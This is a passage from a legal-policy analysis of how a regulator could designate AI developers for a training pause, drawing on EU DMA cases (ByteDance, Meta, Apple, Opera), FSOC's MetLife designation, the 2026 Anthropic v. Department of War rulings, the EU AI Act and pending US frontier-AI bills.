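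Apple's claim about iMessage, its messaging service, failed for a different reason. The Commission had classified iMessage as a type of service that the DMA covers, but after a market investigation it decided not to designate Apple for it. Apple asked the court to strike out the classification too. The judges held the claim inadmissible because a firm can challenge only a measure that changes its legal position, and the DMA's duties apply only to services on the Commission's list, which did not include iMessage. Apple feared that the Commission or national regulators would later hold the classification against it, but the judges said the Commission would have to assess iMessage afresh in any later review and that its view did not bind national regulators.

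Apple also could not use the case to challenge the DMA duty to make its operating system work with other companies' products. The judges said the designation triggered that duty but was not based on it. Apple would have to wait for a Commission decision applying the duty, which it could prompt by asking the Commission to review its compliance plans. That wait may be acceptable when a firm has six months to comply. A developer that had to stop training at once would have more reason to object, so a legislature should probably let it challenge the pause and its designation in the same case.

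A regulator enforcing a pause would also have to decide whether to name a company, a model or a family of models. The choice could determine who is covered. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power to train a base model and then 5 more on each of three versions for different customers, and the law covers models that use more than 110 units. If the regulator counts each version separately and includes the base model's training, each version totals 105 units and none is covered. If it counts the family as one model, the total is 115 units and the family is covered.

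Apple's case suggests that a court would decide whether three versions of a model count as one by reading the legal definition closely. Three versions with the same dangerous ability might well count as one model if the law defined a model by its abilities, but would probably count as three if it defined a model as a particular set of trained parameters. A developer's own publicity could also count against it, as Meta's annual report did.

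The right unit to name may also depend on what the pause forbids. To stop the release of an existing model, a regulator can name that model. To stop training, the regulator would have to name the company or describe the type of training run, because the dangerous model does not exist yet. Naming the company is simpler and harder to evade, but it could stop work on small models that pose no danger.

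The DMA combines the two approaches. The Commission designates the company and then lists the services its duties cover, which let the court remove Marketplace from the list without disturbing the rest of Meta's designation. A pause law could list models in the same way, so that if a court found a mistake about one model, the developer would still be bound for the others.

### When a rival sues over a missing name

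Designating too few firms can also lead to a lawsuit. Opera sued over the Commission's February 2024 decision that Microsoft's browser Edge was not an important gateway, although Edge met the DMA's user thresholds. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), designation would have forced Microsoft to show Edge users on Windows a list of browsers to choose from, and Opera would probably have been on it.

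Opera's right to sue was uncertain. Comte (2025), in *Opera's Edge dispute raises key question*, noted that the DMA gives third parties no official status, although the Commission relies on them for information. The Commission objected that Opera had answered its questions late and incompletely, and had not claimed at the time that Edge was an important gateway. The judges let the case go ahead because Opera had replied to a voluntary request and had no right under the rules to take part in any other way. Its browser was also used almost as much as Edge, so a choice screen could have made a real difference to its business.

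But Opera lost on the substance on 2 September 2026. Its most interesting argument, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, was that Windows users "must pass" through Edge to download a rival browser. The judges accepted that the first download goes through Edge, but noted that Chrome and Firefox had overcome this obstacle. Chrome had 50 to 60 percent of browsing time on Windows, against 20 to 30 percent for Edge. The success of Chrome and Firefox doesn't show that a smaller browser could do the same, but the court was deciding how important Edge was, and most Windows users evidently spent their time in other browsers.

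The European Union's summary of the judgment gives two further grounds. Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft does not control, which limits its power over how websites reach users. And although Microsoft pre-installs Edge and promotes it in other ways, these efforts had not made it an important gateway.

The judges also considered how thoroughly the Commission must investigate before it spares a firm from designation. PPC Land reports that the Commission can't rely only on what the firm tells it. It must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain, but it need not search for everything that might be connected with the case. The Commission had questioned competitors, website owners and other businesses, and fewer than a third of the business users and other participants thought Edge was important or crucial. It had also invited Opera to add anything else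 it thought relevant, and Opera had added nothing.

A paused developer might have an even stronger reason to sue over a rival's omission, since it would be losing ground to that rival every week. There are few enough leading developers that an EU court might accept that the omission affected each of them individually. But the developer would need evidence about its rival's chips and plans, most of which would be secret, and it should give the regulator whatever it had before the decision. If it won, the regulator would only have to reconsider. In the US, section 113 gives a right to sue only to the company that FSOC has designated, so under a similar clause a developer challenging a rival's omission would need another legal route. A regulator in the EU, at least, should therefore record why it left a developer out as carefully as why it named the others.

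### Reasons for naming one firm and sparing another

A firm on the list can also complain that the regulator left similar firms off. Under the EU principle of equal treatment, an institution may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. ByteDance argued that the Commission had broken this principle by treating it worse than other firms.

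The court answered that the Commission must assess each case on its own circumstances and is not bound by its own decisions about other firms. It repeated this to Meta in 2026. ByteDance's comparison with Microsoft also failed on the facts, because ByteDance had given the Commission no usage figures like those for Bing and Edge.

The court required individual assessment, but the judges also went through Meta's comparisons one by one. Without that second step, equal treatment would mean very little, because a regulator can always say that every case is different. Meta asked why the Commission had not treated the chat functions of TikTok and LinkedIn as separate services. The judges replied that these lacked the features that made Messenger separate, such as an app of its own. Meta also objected that Gmail and Outlook had not been designated despite having millions of users. The judges held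 that user numbers alone did not make the services comparable, because Meta had ignored the circumstances in which they operated.

Meta also complained that the Commission had opened market investigations for Apple and Microsoft but not for Meta. The judges found that Meta had not made a strong enough case for one, and added that the Commission has some discretion over whether to investigate. Advocate General Biondi took a different view of that discretion in ByteDance's appeal four months later, so this part of the judges' reasoning may not last.

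A firm that complains of unequal treatment must show that the other firm's situation is comparable, which is difficult when the regulator holds most of the information. The regulator should still be able to point to a difference that matters under the law. Suppose two AI developers own the same number of chips, and the regulator names only one because the other has rented its chips to customers for the next two years. That is a good reason because the rental affects what the second developer can train. Sparing a developer because it is smaller would be a good reason only if its size made it less likely to cross the capability threshold. Sparing it because it had been more cooperative would be hard to defend, unless the law made cooperation relevant.

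### A change just before a pause designation

The Marketplace ruling implies that a presumption can lighten a regulator's burden, but the regulator must still examine a material recent change. How much such a change matters depends on which dates the law makes relevant. Suppose a pause law bases its presumption on computing power over the previous year, and one developer was above the cutoff all year but sold most of its chips a month before the regulator named it. The regulator could still use the previous year's figure to raise the presumption, just as the Commission could use three years of user counts. But if the law applied only to companies that are "developing" advanced models, the regulator would have to consider whether this developer was still doing so. The developer could also use the sale to try to rebut the presumption.

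The examination need not take long. The Commission had five weeks to deal with Meta's new limits, and the judges criticised it for offering almost no analysis, not for failing to do a long study. A regulator might need only a page to explain that a developer had sold its chips to a company that was renting them back to it, but it would not be enough to write that the sale might make no difference, depending on the circumstances.

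Firms may make last-minute changes to escape designation, and a developer that altered its model before the regulator named it would raise the same problem. The judges accepted that a firm cannot normally escape just by rewriting its terms of use. But Meta's limits were real restrictions, and the Commission had to respond to them even though Meta introduced them during the review. To prevent this, a legislature could fix the date on which the regulator must assess every developer and require developers to report later changes, but it would have to accept that the regulator might sometimes pause a developer that no longer posed the danger.

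## Hearings, secret evidence and whether a pause holds during a lawsuit

If a regulator hears from a developer before naming it, the developer can point out mistakes, but it is also warned and could use the time to finish the training run that the pause is supposed to stop. FSOC and the Commission both heard from the firm before designating it, and neither had much reason to fear what the firm would do in the meantime. Even so, the Commission was about eight times as fast as FSOC.

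### Why MetLife waited so much longer than ByteDance

FSOC spent almost fourteen of MetLife's seventeen months on the third stage of its own guidance before proposing to designate the company. Congress did not require that stage.

The steps that section 113 requires took only fifteen weeks. FSOC must send the company written notice of the proposed designation, with reasons. The company then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which FSOC must hold within another 30 days, and FSOC has 60 days after the hearing to decide. According to Collyer, MetLife could submit more material before and after its hearing.

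The Commission did not need to do research on this scale, because ByteDance had to supply TikTok's user numbers itself and the presumption meant nobody had to work out how TikTok might cause harm. ByteDance took a week to answer the preliminary views. The Commission then met the company again on 17 August and designated it 19 days later.

The two sides had been talking for longer than those nine weeks. The General Court counted at least four meetings before the notification, the earliest on 15 December 2022, almost nine months before the designation. A regulator enforcing a pause could also do much of its work early, by collecting information on every large developer before any model crosses the capability threshold. A hearing would then add weeks rather than months.

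### The right to be heard in ByteDance's case

Article 34(1) of the DMA lists the decisions before which the Commission must send a firm its preliminary findings and let it comment. The list omits decisions to designate a firm whose rebuttal was too weak to justify a market investigation, so the General Court held that Article 34(1) did not apply to ByteDance.

ByteDance still had a right to be heard, because Article 34(4) protects the rights of the defence in all proceedings under the DMA, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets everyone respond before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them. EU courts apply this right even when the relevant law does not mention hearings, so the EU could not deny it to AI developers just by leaving hearings out of a pause law.

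ByteDance accepted that there had been many exchanges but said the Commission had not heard it on four points. Two of these complaints failed on the facts. ByteDance's own minutes of the August meeting showed that the two sides had discussed what kinds of evidence the Commission would consider. In its preliminary views, the Commission had also compared TikTok's size with that of Facebook and Instagram, and ByteDance had replied. The judges added that a firm may comment on the facts and law behind a decision but has no right to see the final position in advance.

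On the other two points, the Commission did fail to ask ByteDance for its views. It never told ByteDance that it thought the company had an ecosystem. It also claimed, based on two online articles, that people spent more time on TikTok than on other networks, without first putting that claim to ByteDance.

Neither omission was enough to annul the designation. A firm need only show that a hearing might have changed the decision by letting it defend itself better, not that it would have. ByteDance failed this test on both omissions. The Commission had given other reasons for rejecting the arguments about ecosystems and multi-homing, and ByteDance never disputed that young people spent more time on TikTok.

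An AI developer might do better if the regulator named it mainly because of one capability test and never showed it the result. The decision would then have no other reasons to support it, and the developer could plausibly argue that it would have found a flaw in the test.

### Designating a firm first and hearing it afterwards

Dodd-Frank's emergency route lets FSOC designate a company before giving it a hearing, but only if FSOC finds this necessary or appropriate to prevent or reduce a threat the company poses to financial stability. FSOC must give its final decision and reasons within 30 days after the hearing.

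If everyone used all the time allowed, the company would have its answer after eight weeks. ByteDance waited about as long, but FSOC could designate the company at the start of those eight weeks. FSOC appears never to have used this power, so no court has ruled on whether a hearing after designation would be enough for a financial company.

US courts considered a similar question in 2026, in a dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department was using Anthropic's Claude AI models and wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The formal designation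 followed on 3 March.

This was a procurement measure. It shut Anthropic out of the department's contracts and out of subcontracts for the department's work, but Anthropic could still train new models and sell them to others. Hegseth had also announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The case is still relevant to a pause because the judges had to decide how much warning the government must give an AI developer before acting against it.

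The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, with opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim relief | Granted in March 2026 | Refused on 8 April 2026 |
| Was notice afterwards enough? | No, because the government had shown no urgency | Yes, because it was prompt and Anthropic could then respond |
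| Were the reasons adequate? | No | Yes |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### What the two courts said about notice and reasons

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin weighed Anthropic's interest in its reputation and federal work, the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest in avoiding extra procedure. Anthropic knew the department disliked its contract terms, but it learned only after suing why the department considered it a security risk.

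Lin thought this had caused a mistake that Anthropic could easily have corrected. In a four-page memo, the department warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government did not dispute this evidence and had stopped relying on the warning by the end of the case.

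Lin also drew on a D.C. Circuit decision that August about Hesai, a technology company that the Defense Department had put on its list of "Chinese military companies". Garcia (2026), writing for that court, held that the listing affected a protected interest because it had both reputational and legal consequences. As Lin applied the decision, the government must first tell an organisation its concerns, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency, and a general appeal to national security is not enough.

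The department's reasons did not persuade Lin either. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had stated that they were not, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its top intelligence official, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, had supplied it instead, in a memo he wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The day after the designation became final, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

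Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. This limits how far her ruling applies to a pause. A regulator that rushed its decision but clearly acted out of concern about safety would have a stronger case than the department did, at least on motive.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was much more favourable to the department. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but it lets an agency head "temporarily delay" notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority held that the department had met the constitutional requirement by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then letting the company contest it. According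 to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had the department's decision on its request for reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

The majority also found ample support for the department's reasons. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. The statutes' different wording may explain part of the disagreement with Lin. Section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a description that is hard to apply to a company that openly insists on its contract terms, while Section 4713 covers what "any person" may do.

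The wording explains less of the disagreement about notice, because Lin held that the government can follow a statute exactly and still violate the constitutional right to due process.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

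Until the D.C. Circuit settles this, a US regulator that names developers without warning would be wise to write down why it could not wait. Lin's example of real urgency was a suspected terrorist group that might move its money before the government froze it. An AI developer might similarly finish its training run or copy the model to another country before the regulator acted. The regulator could give a reason specific to the firm, such as that its training run will end in three weeks. A court that followed Lin would probably reject the general reason that advanced AI is dangerous, because it would justify skipping every hearing.

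A legislature could also require notice without giving the developer time to rush its training before a pause takes effect. It might let the regulator stop a particular training run for two weeks from the day it gives notice, and require a hearing within that time. The developer could still challenge the stop in court, but a wrongful two-week stop would harm it much less than a wrongful six-month pause.

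### Evidence that the public or the firm cannot see

A regulator may want to keep evidence from the public, from the firm it is naming, or from both. In MetLife's case, most of the secrecy concerned the public. Collyer released her opinion about a week after deciding the case, but parts of the briefs and the evidence stayed secret. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked to see them. Collyer refused because Dodd-Frank requires FSOC to keep the information it collects confidential.

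The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2017, holding that this clause did not override the public's long-standing right to see court records. It told Collyer to weigh the case for disclosure against the harm it might do. A similar clause in a pause law might therefore not keep a developer's secrets out of public court files. Judges would presumably still protect a description of how a model helped someone design a pathogen, but the legislature could remove the doubt by specifying what courts must keep sealed.

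The published version of the ByteDance judgment gives the company's market value only as more than €75 billion, and TikTok's users in 2020 and 2021 only as more than 45 million. Readers can see that the company passed each threshold without learning by how much. A court could report a capability test the same way, by stating that a model scored above the threshold and leaving out the questions and answers.

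ByteDance knew its own figures, but a firm has a much harder time responding to evidence about somebody else. MetLife had this problem when FSOC refused to show it the full versions of the three earlier designations. The problem would be common in a pause, because the regulator would often name a developer for being close behind another one. Suppose the model that triggered the pause took 100 units of computing power to train, and a rival has 120. The rival could argue that its older chips are less efficient and that its 120 units are worth only 70 of the other developer's. But it can't argue this well if the regulator refuses to say what the 100 units were.

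The court could let the rival's outside lawyers and experts see the figures on condition that they don't share them with the company. This is better than secrecy, but the lawyers could not ask the company's own engineers whether the comparison makes sense. In Anthropic's case, the company's technical staff explained why the department's fears about access were wrong.

The regulator could reduce the problem by sorting its evidence before it gives notice. It can show each developer everything it holds about that developer, since none of this is secret from the developer. It can often give approximate details of the model that triggered the pause, such as the type of chip and a range for the computing power. It would need to withhold only the training methods and the dangerous test results. Lin noted that the government could not blame secrecy for its failure to warn Anthropic, because it had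 filed its entire record on the public docket.

Judges would also need to check whether a dangerous-capability result was right, which they could do without publishing what the model produced. They could ask whether the regulator followed its own testing method, whether it gave the model the same tools and number of attempts as other models, and how far the score was above the threshold. They could also have an independent expert repeat part of the test in a secure setting.

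Courts can also put technical questions to the parties. In April, the D.C. Circuit told Anthropic and the department to explain in their briefs whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked before or after delivery. Anthropic was probably the better source on that question because it had built the models. But a regulator that has tested several developers' models would sometimes know more than any one developer, which makes it more important that someone outside the regulator can check the test results.

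### Suspending a designation during the lawsuit

ByteDance asked the General Court for interim relief when it sued. According to Digital Policy Alert's *EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application for an interim order*, the court refused on 9 February 2024. That was about a month before ByteDance had to comply with most of its new duties. An EU court suspends a decision only if the firm has a reasonable case, the firm would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and the balance of interests favours suspension.

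ByteDance argued that the DMA would harm it by forcing it to reveal how TikTok builds profiles of its users, which would help its competitors. The court's president was not convinced that there was a real risk of confidential information getting out, or that this would do serious and irreparable damage.

EU courts rarely treat lost money as irreparable, because a firm can seek damages later. They make exceptions if the firm might not survive or might permanently lose its market position. US courts can be more willing to treat financial losses as irreparable. In its April 2026 order on Anthropic's request for interim relief in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that some of the company's financial losses would be irreparable, because it could not recover them from the government if it won.

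The court still refused Anthropic's request for a suspension. In deciding such requests, US judges consider how likely the company is to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, how a suspension would affect the other side, and the public interest. The court called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win. It decided for the government after weighing a fairly limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but its ruling still came six and a half months after Anthropic's petition.

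Lin had granted interim relief a few weeks earlier. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found it likely that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. When she made the relief permanent in August, she refused to suspend it for even seven days. She wrote that the government had been complying for more than five months and had not identified any harm.

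That reasoning would be risky in a pause case. If a court suspended a pause and five months passed without a catastrophe, this would be weak evidence that the pause was unnecessary. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Even though the regulator was right about the danger, the developer could point to five months without a catastrophe in 49 cases out of 50.

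A developer would have a stronger claim of irreparable harm than ByteDance did, because no court can give back lost months of training. In the US, a legislature could weaken this claim by promising to compensate developers that the regulator wrongly named, since the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's losses as irreparable only because Anthropic could not recover them. Compensation might be expensive, but it would give the regulator a reason to be careful.

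In the EU, whether a pause holds during a lawsuit would depend largely on who else was paused. If the pause binds every developer near the frontier, each loses time and revenue but roughly keeps its place in the market. If the regulator leaves one out, the others can argue that they are permanently losing ground to it. Naming all the close rivals therefore makes the pause more effective and easier to defend against a request for interim relief.

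By the same reasoning, one suspension could undo the whole pause. Suppose a six-month pause binds three developers, and after one month a court suspends it for one of them. The other two now face five months in which a rival can train freely. They have a better argument about their market position than the first developer had, and a court that agreed with the first developer would find it hard to refuse the other two.

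A court weighing the balance of interests should therefore consider how suspension would affect the whole pause, not only the effect of one more training run. It should also recognize that a finished training run is as hard to undo as a lost month. The regulator could order the developer to delete the model, but the developer's staff would still know how to build it, and somebody might already have copied it.

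Sending every challenge to the same court would help. Under a clause like section 113's, which gives companies a choice of court, developers based in different places could get conflicting orders, much as Anthropic did under two statutes. Congress sent all challenges to exclusions under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit. The government suggested that Congress had also removed that court's power to suspend an exclusion, though the judges did not need to decide this. Removing the power would protect a pause from a mistaken suspension, but a developer named by mistake might then win only after the pause had ended.

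A partial suspension might be a better compromise. The court could let the developer continue training under supervision while keeping the ban on release. This would work fairly well if the main danger was public misuse of the model. It would not work if the danger came from the training itself, for example because a foreign government might steal the model or the developer would use it internally to build a stronger one.

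## Who carries the burden of proof under current and proposed AI laws

FSOC had to build a case against MetLife, while ByteDance had to rebut a presumption. AI laws and bills already use both arrangements. The EU presumes that a model is risky if training it took enough computing power. Three US states cover developers by size, without a finding about any individual developer. One bill in Congress would require the government to justify each order that stopped a model.

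### The EU's presumption from computing power

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers (the companies that put a model on the market) of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models that can do many kinds of task. Providers must test these models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can fall into this group. A model qualifies automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that a model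 has equivalent capabilities or impact.

If the Commission takes the second route, it has no presumption to rely on and must prove its case using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the model's number of parameters, its training data, the computing power behind it, its types of input and output, its benchmark results, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. None has a fixed weight, so the list closely resembles the one Congress gave FSOC. But the Commission's task is easier, because it has to show that one model is comparable to others, while FSOC had to show how a failure would spread through an economy. Test scores level with those of the leading models would probably be most of the evidence the Commission needs.

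Under the first route, the provider must notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* page sets a deadline of two weeks from when the model meets the condition, or from when "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that developers plan training well ahead and allocate computing power at the start. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has finished the model, or even started training it. Early notice would be valuable in a pause, because the regulator would know about large training runs while it could still stop them.

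### Article 52 of the AI Act and Article 3(5) of the DMA

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. Much of the wording of the rule that allows this comes directly from the procedure ByteDance used, but the two texts differ on the most important point.

| Point | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| When the firm must argue | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
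| What it may present | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally" | The same words |
| What the exception rests on | "the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates" | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| When its arguments fail | They do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | They are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks |
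| What happens to weak arguments | The Commission "may reject" them within 45 working days | The Commission "shall reject" them, with no deadline |
| What happens to strong ones | The Commission "may" open a market investigation | Article 52 has no investigation stage |

ByteDance could base its arguments on TikTok's market context, such as its users' use of other networks, but an AI provider has to base its arguments on the model itself. Suppose a company used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that translates very well but is poor at science and programming. The model's narrow range of abilities would be a fairly good argument because it is a characteristic of the model. A promise to sell the model only to vetted customers would be a more doubtful argument because it describes the company's plans.

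The General Court's standard in ByteDance's case, "a high degree of plausibility", would not apply directly to Article 52, because it rested partly on the word "manifestly", which Article 52 does not contain. A court would more likely start from Article 52's phrase "was not able to demonstrate", which suggests a higher standard. Read literally, Article 52 requires an AI provider to show that its model presents no systemic risks at all, whereas ByteDance only had to call a presumption into question.

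There are two reasons to doubt that a court would go so far. First, Article 3(5) of the DMA also uses the word "demonstrate", and the General Court still held that it would be wrong to require conclusive proof. Second, Article 52 requires the Commission to reject arguments that are poorly substantiated *and* fail to demonstrate the absence of risk. Under the DMA, the Commission could investigate further if a provider's arguments were well supported but fell short of a demonstration. Article 52 does not provide for this case, and a provider could argue that the Commission has no duty to reject such arguments.

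The burden of proof would carry over, since the provider has to demonstrate its case. The rule against late evidence probably would too, because both laws require the firm to present its arguments with its notification. That rule would be harsher for AI providers. ByteDance knew how many users it had when it notified the Commission, but an AI provider may have to notify before it can run any tests on the finished model. If a court then refused to consider later test results, the provider could never use its best evidence. A sensible court would probably make an exception for evidence that did not yet exist, and the General Court accepted in ByteDance's case that a firm need not take unrealistic steps.

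If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the provider could ask the General Court to annul the rejection. Apple could not challenge the Commission's view of iMessage because that view imposed no duties, but a rejection here would leave the model subject to the extra duties. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so courts have had little time to rule on disputes about them.

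A provider can also ask the Commission to reassess a model that it designated using Annex XIII. The provider must wait six months after the decision and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then, and the Commission may decline. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. These waits are tolerable for a company that has to write risk reports, but a company designated at the start of a six-month pause could not ask until the day the pause ended. The text gives this right only to providers of designated models and does not mention models that qualified through computing power.

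Classification requires a provider to test and report, but it does not pause training. Where necessary and appropriate, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict a model's release in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. But Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, and a developer could continue to use the model inside the company or sell it outside the EU.

### State laws that name nobody

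California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers without designating them. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", the only group for which the state laws use a revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies. New York uses the same figure, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

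No official decides that a particular developer is dangerous, so a court has no such decision to review. A developer that objects could challenge the law itself, for example by arguing that a duty to publish safety plans compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, or that one state is regulating commerce in all the others. It could also accept the law but deny that it applies, for example by arguing that its training run used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or that the state counted the revenue of a company the developer does not control. MetLife made this kind of argument about the 85 percent test and lost.

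If California sued a developer for a penalty, the state would have to prove that the developer fits the definition, as a plaintiff normally must, and it could do so mostly with records and arithmetic. The developer has no equivalent of Article 52, and showing that its model is harmless would not help, because harmlessness is not part of the definition. This is a crude way to choose firms, but it does little harm while the duties are to publish safety plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits. The laws do not give state officials the power to order a pause.

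### The FRONTIER Act: an order that the government must justify

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The July version would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

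The July text has two separate systems. Coverage follows stated criteria, as in the state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the lowest tier consists of everyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. All of these amounts cover the previous 36 months, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures them again on the first day of each month. Meta limited Marketplace listings just before a decision, but a developer could not escape a tier by cutting its budget in the same way, because three years of spending would still count.

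The second system comes close to a pause designation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The two orders together would last about four and a half months, so a six-month pause would need at least one renewal.

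The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order. The developer could then sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. That would prevent a split between courts like the one Anthropic faced in 2026. Unless the Act provided otherwise, judges would presumably apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, as Collyer did. A provisional order would often expire before they could rule, though US courts can still decide such a case if the same dispute is likely to recur.

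The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as provide help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, or evade its developer's control. The Secretary would find it much harder than FSOC did to leave out likelihood, because it is difficult to call a risk foreseeable and material without some estimate of how likely it is, even a non-numerical one.

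The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is looser about timing than the term suggests. It covers a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so it may be enough that the risk exists today, even if the harm would come in a year. A developer would answer that this reading gives the word "imminent" no effect. After *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between these readings using its own independent judgment.

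The bill also leaves open whether the government must consider cost before issuing an emergency order. The standard that licensed private auditors would use to assess very large developers balances benefits against dangers and mentions the probability of each. According to Trahan's summary, an emergency order requires imminent catastrophic risk, and the definition of that term includes no such balancing. The government could argue, as FSOC did without success before Collyer, that Congress left cost out on purpose.

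These orders fit the developer whose model has just crossed a capability threshold, but they fit its rivals badly, because the Secretary's finding is about a model and a rival a few months behind may not have a dangerous one yet. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rival halfway through its first run of that size could argue that it has no frontier model for the Secretary to suspend, even though the bill already counts it as a frontier developer. The government would reply that Congress can't have meant to allow orders against "development" only once development was over. Congress could settle this by adding "or is being trained" to the definition.

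The evidence would also be uneven. Only very large developers would have to let one of the private auditors examine their records, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. A smaller rival catching up quickly would have no such auditor, so the Secretary would know least about the developers that are hardest to judge. The new office in the Commerce Department might struggle to fill the gap, because a regulator that carries the burden of proof needs many people to gather evidence and, according to the title of an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

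### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. The developer would have to wait if the government were slow, whereas MetLife carried on without new duties when FSOC was slow. An applicant for a licence normally has to show that it qualifies, as makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids had to show the FDA, so the burden would probably fall on the developer even without a formal presumption.

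Under licensing, the regulator could keep any developer's model off the market by refusing to approve it, without predicting which developer would be first to build something dangerous. But developers would need approval only for release, so they could keep training while they waited, and a pause is meant to cover training too.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process but do not describe the hearing or name a court. These details matter more than usual because Hashim and colleagues expect the emergency power to start almost immediately, while most of the Act would wait 18 months. The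 government could therefore order developers to halt well before it had written the safety standards that would help them predict such an order.

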